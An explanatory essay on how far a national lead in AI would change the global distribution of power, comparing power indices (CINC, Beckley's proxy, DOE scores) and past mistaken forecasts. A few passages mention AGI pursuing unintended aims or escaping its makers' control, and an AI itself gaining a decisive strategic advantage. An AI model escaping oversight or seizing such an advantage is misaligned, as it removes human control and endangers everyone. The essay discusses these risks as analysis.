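# How much would an AI lead change the global distribution of power?

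## What is an AI lead, and what is it claimed to do?

An AI lead is the distance between the country furthest ahead in artificial intelligence and the next one. Many people in government and the AI industry expect this lead to determine which states get their way in the coming decades. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes an administration "laying the groundwork for American AI dominance" and asks whether AI will cause a second Great Divergence. The first was the gap in wealth and strength that opened in the nineteenth century between countries that industrialised and those that did not. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hopes that democracies will secure a "commanding lead by 2028".

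Other analysts doubt that dominance would follow. In *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes considers the most favourable case for the leader, in which the United States or China builds AI that matches human beings. He concludes that this success "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance".

The disagreement is only partly about AI. Someone can believe that machines will soon outperform people at most mental work and still doubt that the first country to have them will dominate the others, because much else has to happen before the invention leads to dominance.

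### Power as resources and power as outcomes

The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do, and scholars still start from this definition. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would call this power, since they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who sends traffic left when it was about to go straight does have power over the drivers.

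Dahl also turned the idea into a number. Let p₁ be the probability that B does the thing when A acts (by asking, threatening or promising), and p₂ the probability that B does it when A does nothing. The amount of A's power is then

M = p₁ − p₂

In Dahl's example, a student has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. If a polite request leaves the chance at one in a hundred, M is zero, even if the professor is eminent. M is negative if B reliably does the opposite of what A wants.

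A state's economy, army and data centres are what Dahl calls the base of its power. This base is "inert, passive" until a government does something with it, and then the other side has to respond. Dahl argues that, strictly speaking, two actors' power can be compared only by the responses they get, and that comparing their resources is an informed guess about those responses. He also saw no valid way to add up different kinds of response. For example, a professor can get ten students to a Friday exam, and the New Haven police can stop about half of the illegal student parking near his office. Dahl thought any answer to which of them has more power would be arbitrary. Calling a state "the most powerful country in the world" raises the same difficulty, because the phrase sums up many relationships over many issues.

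The Vietnam War is the usual example of a country with far greater resources failing to get the outcome it wanted. The United States had a much larger economy than North Vietnam, command of the air, a nuclear arsenal and, at the peak, more than half a million troops in Vietnam. It wanted South Vietnam to remain separate and non-communist, but North Vietnamese forces took Saigon in 1975.

National power is a state's capacity to get its way with other states, and the distribution of power is how much of that capacity each state has. Analysts nearly always estimate it from resources, because they can count resources before a contest but can observe the outcome only afterwards.

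### The technology

Economists call steam and electricity general-purpose technologies because they kept improving for decades and changed work across most of the economy. Many economists and strategists put AI in the same class. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or from one country to another, matters a great deal for these technologies because they do very little for a nation when only a few businesses use them.

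A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models, so a country's supply of compute limits how good its models can get and how many copies it can run.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays by specialists in AI and international relations, let each contributor choose a definition. It notes that most of them included valuable tasks, performance at or above the human level, a general range of abilities, and some autonomy. These elements don't clearly establish when AGI has been reached. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable",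 which is a problem for any theory in which much depends on who crosses it first.

Superintelligence is a further stage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and warns that AI developments could rupture the balance of power. The boldest predictions about AI leads concern superintelligence, but people often quote them as if they applied to whichever company currently has the best chatbot.

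### Three kinds of lead

A country can be ahead in model capability, meaning its best models can do things no one else's can. It can also be ahead in compute, with more chips and more electricity to run them, or in adoption, with a larger share of its people, firms and public bodies using AI. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the RAND Corporation, models competition between two economies in much the same way, with separate gaps for technology quality, deployment intensity and hardware capacity.

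A country can lead in developing AI without leading in its use. According to Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025*, the United States led in both AI infrastructure and frontier models at the end of 2025 but ranked 24th in use, with 28.3% of its working-age population using AI. The United Arab Emirates ranked first, with 64.0%. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026 the United States rose to 21st, at 31.3%, while the Emirates reached 70.1%. In the second quarter, the United States reached 33.0% and remained 21st, according to *微软报告* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

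Microsoft's ranking counts users, which is a crude measure of adoption, so the Emirates' position in it is not good evidence that the country will become a superpower. A country where a third of adults hand whole projects to AI agents may well gain more than one where two thirds ask a chatbot for recipes. But the figures do show that the country with the best models doesn't automatically make the widest use of them.

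A developer may also trail by less in model capability than in compute. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) reports that American export controls have left China short of compute, and that some Chinese developers have made up ground by gaining unauthorised access to American models and extracting their capabilities, a practice called "adversarial distillation". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that Chinese developers are also pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of what Beijing wants from them.

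Experts had anticipated this kind of split. The technologists, policymakers and scholars consulted for *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) thought China highly unlikely to produce a major new advance, but their discussions left open that it might do better at building existing AI into its workflows, weapons and systems. If that had fully come true, the answer to "who leads in AI?" would have depended on whether leading meant producing new advances or putting existing AI to use.

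### The strong claim

Most versions of the strong claim rely on a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other superiority large enough to allow complete world domination. In Bostrom's account, whether a single project could get one depends mostly on how quickly AI improves. If machines go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, a project with a lead of a few months would finish before the next one had begun, and could prevent anyone from following. If the change takes decades, several projects will probably complete it at about the same time, and none will get the advantage. A project that did get it could set up what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making body at the top. The advantage could belong to a country, a company, or the AI itself.

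This is a very demanding standard. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that it depends on circumstances. A technology that could have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination may also be much harder than destruction. The United States and Russia can each destroy the other, but neither can give the other orders. To dominate, a state might have to be safe from every attack its rivals could mount, including attacks they have not yet invented.

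Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned Bostrom's possibility into a forecast about states. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), states, "Whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage". He argues that a country with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, working day and night. They could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so even a country that was only slightly ahead in time would gain a large lead in weapons.

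Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years could bring a military superiority as lopsided as that of the American-led coalition over Iraq in 1991. A lead of only months might be enough if there is a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI at an accelerating pace, because those months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Aschenbrenner expects an economic advantage to follow, with growth plausibly in the tens of percent a year, so that within a decade at most the leaders' output would be far larger than everyone else's. This follows if the growth rates are right, since an economy growing at 30% a year becomes almost fourteen times as large in ten years, while one growing at 3% becomes about a third larger.

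The claim depends on a large condition that a lead in today's models does not meet. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that could slow things down. He is also far from confident that the United States would keep its lead, because he thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms or the trained models. He thinks a lead would be decisive but easy to lose. People who cite him for the first claim tend to leave out the second.

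### The case against automatic dominance

In the CNAS report, Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks what a government could do with it. A state that has AGI would still have to apply it to gain wealth, power and influence. The AGI would have to do specific valuable tasks at a better price than the alternatives. Stokes says that turning AGI into these gains could sometimes prove unworkable. For example, a brilliant submarine design is of limited use to a navy whose shipyards are full until the 2030s.

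Stokes names five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the United States and China:

- AGI could raise a country's economic growth and productive capacity.
- It could allow one state to consolidate its influence over the global information environment, meaning what people around the world read, watch and hear.
- It could provide new military capabilities.
- It could fail on a large scale, by pursuing aims its makers never intended or by escaping their control.
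- It could have political effects further downstream, and one of Stokes's recommendations is to cushion societies so that AGI does not wear away their cohesion.

The danger of losing control of AGI fits poorly with the image of a race, because whoever reaches AGI first also faces its accidents first and may be the one harmed. *National Power After AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly criticises analyses that treat AI as making each side's aircraft and businesses ten per cent better, because they leave out the new vulnerabilities, costs and accident risks that come with adoption.

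Stokes describes the report's method as "informed speculation". Aschenbrenner is speculating too, since no state has yet had AGI while its rival lacked it. But Stokes's claim is easier to defend. Stokes claims only that AGI would "not automatically" lead to dominance, which could be true even if it usually did. The claim still means that anyone who predicts dominance has to explain how a state would turn AGI into power.

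### From a lead to power

Four things have to happen before an AI lead changes the distribution of power.

To change the distribution of power, a lead has to last long enough for its owner to use it. Rivals try to catch up by investing, imitating the leader, hiring away its staff and stealing its technology.

Many firms, ministries and armed forces then have to adopt the technology for important work. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has built a theory of great-power competition around this widespread adoption, known as diffusion.

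Adoption has to add to the country's economic or military resources. CSET's deeper objection is that AI may, over the longer term, change how nations create power, so a state could accumulate the resources that used to matter and find that others now matter more.

To count as power under Dahl's definition, the resources must also change what other states do. Other governments might give way, but they might also form alliances, build more missiles or attack the leading state's data centres before it is too late. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that political leaders will act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right.

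Because the steps multiply, a single weak step limits the whole sequence. In a hypothetical case where three steps each pass on 90% of the advantage and the fourth passes on 10%, about 7% gets through. Perfecting the three strong steps would raise the total only to 10%, while doubling the weak one to 20% would raise it to about 15%. A better frontier model is an improvement at the start of the sequence, so if adoption is the weak step, most of that improvement will be lost.

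The same thing happens inside a single step. If a job takes ten hours and AI does six hours of the work instantly, the job still takes four hours, and making the AI more intelligent won't shorten it further. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay from the National Bureau of Economic Research, calls such remainders "weak links". People with a desktop computer today have a hundred million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but they are not a hundred million times as productive. Growth in the United States has been around 2% a year for 150 years. The essay still considers it distinctly possible that growth will accelerate, though weak links would slow the acceleration.

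One good reply from believers in the strong claim is that later steps in the sequence can strengthen earlier ones. In Sytsma's model, better technology makes wider deployment easier, deployment yields lessons that improve the technology, and the profits pay for more hardware. Thousands of simulations with different assumptions produced two patterns: either imitation and slow investment eroded the early lead, or the feedback passed a critical strength and even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance, sometimes without an intelligence explosion. A step that looks weak today could therefore strengthen as the leader pulls ahead. But this result depends on generous assumptions, including that AGI can substitute perfectly for human labour and that its owners can deploy it reliably, which comes close to assuming that adoption will not be the weak step.

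The other reply is that a leader might not need broad adoption first. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligent systems could be enough for a decisive advantage before anyone has deployed them widely, for instance by shutting down an enemy's armed forces through hacking. In that case, slow adoption by hospitals and insurance companies would not matter, and neither would economic growth. The lead would still have to last long enough for the attack, and the attack would have to work the first time, against an opponent that may have nuclear weapons.

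## How is national power measured, and how well do the measures predict who wins?

The Composite Indicator of National Capability (CINC) is the index political scientists use most often to measure national power. David Singer and two colleagues introduced it in 1972 for the Correlates of War project, which collects data on states and their wars since 1816. Williams writes in *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, that it is hard to find a study of conflict that doesn't use CINC.

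### How CINC works

CINC combines six quantities:

- military spending
- military personnel
- iron and steel production
- primary energy consumption
- total population
- urban population

For each one, researchers work out the country's share of the world total. The score is the plain average of the six shares:

CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

A country with a tenth of the world's total of each item on the list, such as soldiers or steel, scores 0.10, and a country with all of every item would score 1.

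Because CINC's components are shares, a country's score depends on which other countries are in the dataset. Suppose a state has 100 million of the world's one billion people, or 10%. If a newly independent country of 250 million joins the list, the first state's share drops to 8%. Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Power of Nations*, count this among the reasons CINC works badly for comparisons over long periods. They also think it ranks the great powers wrongly. CINC made the Soviet Union look far stronger in the 1980s than its collapse showed it to be, because the Soviet government put so much of its economy into the armed forces. On the same index, China overtook the United States in 1995 and has scored far higher since, though few people who lived through the late 1990s would say China was the stronger country then.

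Earlier researchers tried replacing the index's equal weights with other weights and found that the results hardly changed. Adding nuclear weapons as a seventh component also made only a marginal difference, according to work that Fisunoglu and colleagues cite. This is odd for an index of power, since nuclear weapons changed what great powers dare to do to one another. Because the index is an average of shares, it can include a new kind of weapon only as one more quantity, and the same would be true of AI.

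### Net resources

In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley makes a more basic objection, that CINC and GDP are gross measures. They count what a country has or makes without subtracting most of what it costs to run the country. A large, poor country may produce a great deal, but its people eat most of the food, its factories waste energy and materials, and its government needs police and soldiers to keep order at home. Beckley argues that a state competes with its net resources, meaning what remains after the costs of production, welfare and internal security. This would explain how Britain could defeat China in the nineteenth century even though China had the larger economy.

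Nobody has records of all these costs going back two hundred years, so Beckley uses a stand-in. He multiplies GDP, which captures size, by GDP per capita, which captures roughly how efficiently the country turns people into output. With P for population, this gives

GDP × (GDP / P) = GDP² / P

If two countries have the same GDP but one has four times as many people, the more populous one scores a quarter as much. A country's score doubles if its population doubles at the same income per head, but quadruples if its income per head doubles with the same population.

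The formula is a rule of thumb. The idea of net resources doesn't imply that output should be squared, and squaring it gives strange results in extreme cases. Switzerland has nine million people and a GDP of about $1 trillion at market exchange rates, while India has 1.46 billion people and a GDP of about $4.1 trillion. Beckley's proxy makes Switzerland roughly nine times as powerful as India, so it isn't suitable for ranking every country in the world.

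The more important test of an index is whether it predicts who wins. Beckley counted how often the side that scored higher on each index won in wars and lesser military disputes between 1816 and 2010.

| Index | Winners predicted in 54 bilateral wars | Winners predicted in 276 disputes |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 68% | 64% |
| CINC | 70% | 64% |
| GDP × GDP per capita | 78% | 70% |

A coin would get about half of them right, so all three indices carry some information. Beckley's proxy does best on both lists.

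The proxy's advantage in wars is small, though. It was right in 78% of the 54 wars and CINC in 70%, a difference of about four wars. The evidence for Beckley's proxy is strongest if the two indices disagreed in only four wars and his was right in all of them. Even then, if the indices were equally good, his would have a one in sixteen chance of being right all four times. If they disagreed more often and CINC was sometimes right, the evidence is weaker. The disputes are better evidence because the gap there is about 17 cases. But the same countries appear in many of the disputes, so the 276 disputes are weaker evidence than 276 unrelated contests would be.

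Beckley also reran 24 published studies with his proxy instead of their original measure of power, and the statistical model fitted the data better in most of them. This supports his proxy only mildly, because power was often just one of several factors in the models, and a better fit to past data can come from anything that tracks wealth, including the quality of a country's government.

### The fights that never happen

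All of these tests share a selection problem. Weak states rarely start fights they expect to lose, and they often give in before a strong state has to fight them. The recorded contests therefore include too many close matches and too many cases where the weaker side knew something the index doesn't capture, such as how little the stronger side cared. As a result, the tests tend to understate how much power affects who wins.

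So resources may well matter more than a 70% success rate suggests. When a much stronger state gets its way by making a demand, no war follows, so the case is missing from Beckley's list of wars. Selection may also tilt the comparison between the indices. If governments judged their rivals by soldiers and steel, they would have avoided the wars that looked hopeless by that standard. CINC would then have only the hard cases left to predict, and some of the proxy's lead could come from governments having ignored it when they chose their wars.

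Carroll and Kenkel are much harsher about CINC in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019). They test the capability ratio, the usual way to compare two countries' CINC scores (one side's score divided by the sum of both), and find it "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how military disputes end.

This is compatible with Beckley's 64% because the two tests measure different things. Beckley counts how often the higher-scoring side won. Carroll and Kenkel test predicted probabilities for every outcome, including stalemate, which is how most disputes end. They compare these predictions with those of a forecaster who knows only how common each outcome is. That forecaster already does quite well by giving stalemate a high probability every time, and the capability ratio removes almost none of the remaining error.

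Carroll and Kenkel then built a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, from the same underlying data. They gave the components of CINC as separate predictors to a machine-learning system, which combined several prediction methods according to how well each worked. CINC gives steel and population equal weight in every pairing of countries, whereas a learned model can give steel more weight in some pairings than in others, and can count a large army for less when the other side spends far more per soldier. The DOE score was "an order of magnitude better" than the capability ratio at predicting dispute outcomes.

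A score that predicts ten times better than the capability ratio may still predict poorly. If the capability ratio removed 2% of the forecaster's error, for example, the better score would remove 20% and leave 80%. The finding is stronger evidence that CINC's averaging loses most of the information the raw figures hold about who wins than that outcomes can be predicted well.

The choice of measure also changes what scholars conclude about war. Carroll and Kenkel used DOE scores to repeat a 2008 study by Reed and colleagues. Unlike the original study, they found that conflict was always most likely when the state that benefited least from existing arrangements held most of the power. They also repeated 18 other analyses of pairs of countries, and DOE scores usually improved the models, both on the data used to build them and on data held back for testing.

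Williams gives a simpler demonstration of how fragile these results are, using CINC scores for 1816 to 2014 to test two old theories about power and war. Balance-of-power theory expects peace when states are evenly matched, because none can impose its will. Power transition theory expects trouble when a rising state draws level with the dominant one. Williams found that the stronger country in a pair more often started the confrontation, as balance-of-power theory expects. But when Williams asked only whether a confrontation broke out, unequal pairs were less likely to have one, as power transition theory expects. Williams admits not knowing why the results contradict each other.

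In both versions the effect was tiny. By the first model's estimate, doubling a country's CINC score relative to another's raises the odds that it starts a confrontation in a given year by about 6%, and those odds are already very low. Sharing a border matters far more. If AI greatly raised one country's CINC score, models of this kind would predict hardly any change in how often it fights.

### Is a large, poor population a burden?

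Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed another correction in 2020, called surplus domestic product. It subtracts from GDP what the population needs for bare subsistence, set at $3 per person per day, on the reasoning that a government can't spend that part of output on weapons. The idea is similar to Beckley's, but the adjustment is much smaller. It subtracts about $1,100 per person per year, which matters a lot for a country of subsistence farmers and barely at all for a rich one.

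Fisunoglu and colleagues compared surplus domestic product with plain GDP for the great powers since 1980 and found little difference. Countries ranked in a similar order and overtook one another at similar dates on both measures, although India's surplus domestic product grew more slowly than its GDP because so many of its people are still poor.

They also doubt the premise. North Vietnam was poor, but it mobilised its people more effectively than the richer South did. In their view, what matters is whether a government can reach its population, whatever the population earns. They therefore multiply GDP by a score from 0 to 1 for political capacity, which they call absolute political extraction. To get it, they estimate the most tax a government could raise given its economy (for instance, how much the country mines, farms and exports), compare that with what it actually raises, and adjust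 for life expectancy. They compare actual taxes with a maximum because taxes get harder to raise as they rise. Guatemala could go from 10% of GDP to 15% more easily than Belgium could go from 45% to 50%.

On this measure China came close to parity with the United States around 2019, partly because the American score for political capacity had fallen faster after 2010. Beckley's proxy uses much the same economic data but gives a very different result, because it penalizes China heavily for its population. Beckley treats an extra hundred million people on modest incomes mainly as a burden on the state, while Fisunoglu and colleagues treat them as people a capable government can tax and recruit.

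Beckley's side has the better evidence so far, despite the small number of wars, because it tests indexes against the outcomes of those wars. Fisunoglu and colleagues mostly judge an index by whether its account of the last forty years seems right to them. But they have a point about motivation and organisation, and Vietnam is hard to explain with any index built on wealth.

Mark Souva's measure of material military power is based on the military equipment that states possess and excludes their economies. That makes it a better guide to what a country could fight with next month but a worse guide to what it could build in ten years, which is the timescale that much of the argument about AI concerns.

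### The objection to any single total

In *Methods of National Power Analysis*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Kitchen (2026) argues that the search for a better total score for national power is misguided when the purpose is to guide policy. Kitchen calls it a "category mistake" to treat an index as a state's general ability to impose its will.

Like Dahl, Kitchen separates power from the resources behind it. Kitchen also warns against the opposite error of confusing power with its successful use, since few people would say that the United States was less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s.

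Resources are hard to add up because, according to Kitchen, states mostly can't turn one kind into another the way people exchange money for goods. A country can't trade its central place in the world's payment systems for submarines when a naval crisis begins. Each resource could be weighted by its usefulness if all of international politics came down to one kind of contest, but states want many different things from one another. With no common unit, whoever builds the index has to choose the weights, as Ray Cline did in 1977 when he put marks for national strategy and will into his formula. The builder then has to check the ranking by whether it seems plausible.

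Kitchen is just as critical of the data. Military spending rises when a project runs over budget, when veterans' pensions cost more, or when officials steal from procurement, and none of that makes a country stronger. In 2014 Nigeria updated its method for calculating GDP, which raised the figure by 89%. No serious scholar thought the country's power had nearly doubled. Beckley's proxy squares the change, so the revision would have multiplied Nigeria's score by about 3.6.

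Kitchen instead recommends assessing power separately in each domain, meaning each aspect of another state's behaviour that a government wants to affect. The analyst then has to say how a resource is supposed to produce an effect there, and whether the advantage that counts is being first, being far ahead of the next country, or being close to the frontier. The kind of advantage matters for AI because all of the indices above assume that power rises smoothly with resources, so that a country 5% ahead has slightly more power than its rival. A 5% lead could decide a contest in AI that was winner-take-all, but it might make no difference if being near the frontier were enough. Kitchen would then have governments run war games and other simulations to find out what an opponent does when someone tries to use the advantage. For example, a weaker state that cares more about an issue may keep coming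 back to it after the stronger one has lost interest.

Still, forecasters need some measure of power. A finance ministry planning for 2040 can't run a war game for every relationship the country might have by then. Kitchen partly agrees, writing that governments need some assessment of power for long-term planning and that totals are a useful baseline for scholars building theories. A total that predicts the winner in 70% of disputes has some predictive value, even if it is crude.

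But a measure can be trusted only for the kind of contest it has been tested on. Beckley's figures give some reason to expect the country with the higher score to win a war, but not to win a vote at the United Nations or persuade a third country to buy its AI models. The DOE score partly answers Kitchen's objection because it estimates the chance that one particular country would beat another in a dispute. This makes it closer to Dahl's idea of power than any national total, although it covers only military disputes.

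### The United States and China on different indices

How much this matters for AI is easiest to see with real numbers. In the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025, the United States had a GDP of about $30.6 trillion and China about $19.4 trillion at market exchange rates. The populations were roughly 342 million and 1.405 billion. Beckley's proxy gives

(30.6 / 19.4)² × (1,405 / 342) ≈ 10.2

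so the United States comes out about ten times as powerful as China.

CINC puts China ahead. Rounded shares from standard statistics for 2024 are enough for an approximate score.

| Component | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending | 37% | 12% |
| Military personnel | 6% | 10% |
| Iron and steel | 4% | 53% |
| Energy consumption | 16% | 27% |
| Population | 4% | 17% |
| Urban population | 6% | 20% |
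| Average | 12% | 23% |

On the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), the United States has about half of China's power (a ratio of 0.53). Steel accounts for most of the gap, and without it the ratio would be 0.80. China makes more than half of the world's steel, and CINC counts all of China's output as national capability, even though much of it has gone into apartment blocks.

Suppose AI raises American output by 20% relative to China's, which would be a large gain. The gain has to be relative because equal percentage increases in both countries would leave the ratio unchanged. Beckley's proxy squares output, so the American advantage grows by a factor of 1.2², or 1.44. The next table compares this with the other indices. It also includes GDP at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in China and puts the Chinese economy at about $41 trillion.

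| Index | US power relative to China's | After a 20% relative gain in US output |
|---|---|---|
| CINC (approximate) | 0.53 | 0.53 to 0.58 |
| GDP, purchasing power parity | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Surplus domestic product, purchasing power parity | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| GDP, market exchange rates | 1.58 | 1.89 |
| Beckley's proxy, purchasing power parity | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Beckley's proxy, market exchange rates | 10.2 | 14.7 |

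The higher CINC figure depends on the United States also spending a fifth more on its armed forces and using a fifth more energy. If it did neither, its score would not change, because CINC doesn't include GDP.

The choice of index affects the measured power ratio far more than the AI gain does. The ratio changes by a factor of about 19 between the top and bottom rows, while the AI gain changes it by a factor of 1.44 at most. Even switching Beckley's proxy from purchasing power parity to market exchange rates multiplies the American advantage by about 4.5. To get the same effect from AI, the United States would have to more than double its output relative to China's. The AI gain also doesn't change which country is ahead on any row. With or without it, China has nearly twice America's power on CINC, and the United States is dominant on Beckley's proxy.

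Williams, who has compared many of these measures, finds them all strongly correlated and advises researchers that the choice between them is unlikely to make a massive difference. The measures can be strongly correlated across nearly 200 countries and still disagree about a few, because any sensible index puts the United States far above Malta, and thousands of comparisons like that produce a high correlation. The indices disagree most about countries that are large but only moderately rich, such as China, which is in the AI race.

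The size of the increase in relative power depends on the index. The same event is a 44% increase on one index, a 20% increase measured by GDP, and somewhere between nothing and about 10% measured by CINC. Someone who has settled on the first index may reasonably care only about the change, and 44% is large. Only growth on the scale of the most explosive forecasts would make the choice of index unimportant.

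### What the indices would miss about AI

The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) would miss most of an AI lead. It counts a data centre by the electricity it uses, whether the centre is designing drugs or generating advertisements, so chips that did the same work with less electricity would lower a country's score. Replacing soldiers with autonomous drones would also lower the score, unless total military spending rose.

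GDP would include AI once people paid for its products, but price is a poor guide to what AI does for a state. If competition makes an excellent model nearly free, the model adds little to GDP directly, however useful it is to a weapons laboratory. A new data centre, by contrast, adds to GDP while it is being built, even if nobody ever finds a profitable use for it. GDP also records where production happens but not who can stop it. A country that makes an irreplaceable part for everyone else's AI chips may earn a modest income from it and still have a great deal of leverage.

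Beckley's proxy has these faults too, and it squares the resulting errors. It also uses GDP per capita as a stand-in for efficiency and low costs at home, and AI could break that link. If machines produced most of a country's output and millions of people lost their jobs, income per head would rise while the government faced higher welfare bills and perhaps more unrest. Beckley wants to subtract these costs, but his proxy would show a large gain in net resources. Surplus domestic product wouldn't capture them either, since it subtracts the same few dollars a day for everyone. The tax-based index of Fisunoglu and colleagues might do better. If the profits from AI went to companies that the government failed to tax, the country's score for political capacity would tend to fall, offsetting some of the rise in GDP.

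A count of military equipment like Souva's would not measure software improvements well, because an air force that installs much better targeting software in its old aircraft still has the same number of aircraft.

The DOE score has a less obvious weakness. It predicts better than CINC because it was trained on past disputes to estimate how soldiers, steel, energy and people combine to produce victories. If AI changed how they combine, for instance by making large armies less useful, the score would still reflect the old pattern until enough new disputes had occurred to retrain it.

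## Why have forecasts of national power gone wrong?

Forecasting a country's power means guessing what resources it will have and what its government will manage to do with them. Since the 1950s, well-informed people have guessed badly about the Soviet Union, Japan, China and Russia. In each case, the best-known mistake was to overestimate the country.

### The Soviet Union

Ray Cline, who had run the CIA's analysis branch in the 1960s, published an index of what he called perceived power in 1977. The formula was

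P = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

Cline scored countries on their population and territory, economy, military strength, national strategy and will to carry it out. His scores made the Soviet Union, which broke up fourteen years later, about twice as powerful as the United States.

The gap came mainly from the second bracket. Because it multiplies everything else, a country with a mark of 1.2 is rated twice as powerful as one with the same resources and a mark of 0.6. Cline marked the United States down heavily after its defeat in Vietnam. He was right that will matters, but he had no way to measure it, and his marks reflected the mood of the 1970s.

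The CIA had far better evidence, but its forecasts in the 1950s were still wrong. Its director, Allen Dulles, told Congress in 1959 that if Soviet industry kept growing at 8 or 9% a year, the gap between the Soviet and American economies would be "dangerously narrowed" by 1970 unless American industry grew faster. But the agency noticed the Soviet slowdown early. In January 1964 it reported that growth had dropped below 2.5% in the previous two years, as Trachtenberg recounts in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018). In 1984 it estimated that Soviet output had fallen from 58% of America's in 1975 to 55%.

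Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan later accused the CIA of estimating the Soviet economy at three times its real size and missing its decline. Trachtenberg thinks the estimates of size were probably too high, though not by nearly that much, and shows that the CIA did not miss the decline. In *Measuring the Performance of a Communist Command Economy* (1998), the economic historian Angus Maddison also praised the agency's work on growth rates. The CIA's own history, *Watching the Bear*, calls the agency's longer-term growth predictions "remarkably accurate", but it compares them with the CIA's own later estimates of growth, which is a lenient test.

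Paul Samuelson, who wrote the best-known economics textbook of the period, held on to the error much longer. In the 1961 edition, he estimated that Soviet output was about half of America's and growing faster, and predicted that it would overtake America's between 1984 and 1997. According to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010), by 1980 he had moved the dates to between 2002 and 2012, with little explanation beyond bad weather. The 1989 edition still included the claim that "a socialist command economy can function and even thrive", according to Bet On It's *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?*.

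Through at least ten editions, Campbell McConnell's rival textbook showed the Soviet economy growing faster than the American one, yet it put Soviet output at half of America's in both 1963 and 1990. If the Soviet economy had grown three percentage points faster than the American one each year from 1963, it would have been the larger of the two by 1987.

*Soviet growth and American textbooks* (Levy and Peart, 2011) attributes the textbooks' mistaken forecasts of Soviet growth partly to their economic model. Samuelson and McConnell taught that every country chooses between uses of its resources, such as guns or butter, and they assumed that each country used its resources efficiently. The Soviet Union invested more of its output than the United States, so on that assumption it had to grow faster. Politics alone doesn't explain the mistake, since two textbook writers further to the left, Lorie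 Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner, avoided it by describing how Soviet institutions worked. The CIA's economists eventually also concluded that the problem was how efficiently the Soviet Union used its resources. It kept adding workers and machines but got less and less out of them.

### Japan and the Fifth Generation

In *The Emerging Japanese Superstate* (1970), the futurist Herman Kahn predicted that Japan's output would probably match America's by about the end of the century. In the 1980s this seemed to be happening. Japanese firms were beating American ones in cars and memory chips. Clyde Prestowitz, a former American trade negotiator, subtitled his 1988 book *Trading Places* "How We Allowed Japan to Take the Lead".

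Measured in dollars, Japan's GDP rose from about 33% of America's in 1985 to about 73% in 1995. The whole increase came from the yen's rise, from roughly 240 to the dollar to 94. In yen, the Japanese economy grew more slowly than the American economy did in dollars. By 1995, Japan's share and land prices had collapsed from their 1989 levels, its working-age population was about to shrink, and it had already copied most of what it could from richer countries. In 2025, Japan's GDP was about 14% of America's.

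Japan was also expected to lead in AI. In 1982 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers. These would run many processors side by side, reason by formal logic from large stores of knowledge, and eventually converse in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that the country that controlled this technology would gain great economic power. They wanted a comparable American effort and partly got one in 1983, when the Pentagon started its Strategic Computing programme with plans to spend about $1 billion.

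The Japanese engineers built working parallel machines. By the time they finished, ordinary commercial processors had improved so much that few customers wanted special hardware for logic programs. Reasoning from hand-written rules had also turned out to be a poor way to build general intelligence. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had good evidence that Japan was investing in AI, but very little that this kind of AI would work.

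### China's moving date

In 2003, Goldman Sachs published the best-known early forecast of when China's GDP would pass America's. The predicted date has since moved both earlier and later.

| Forecast made in | Forecaster | China's GDP passes America's |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Goldman Sachs | 2039 |
| 2009 | Goldman Sachs | 2027 |
| 2010 | *The Economist* | 2019 |
| 2020 | Centre for Economics and Business Research, London | 2028 |
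| 2022 | Centre for Economics and Business Research | 2036 |
| 2022 | Goldman Sachs | about 2035 |

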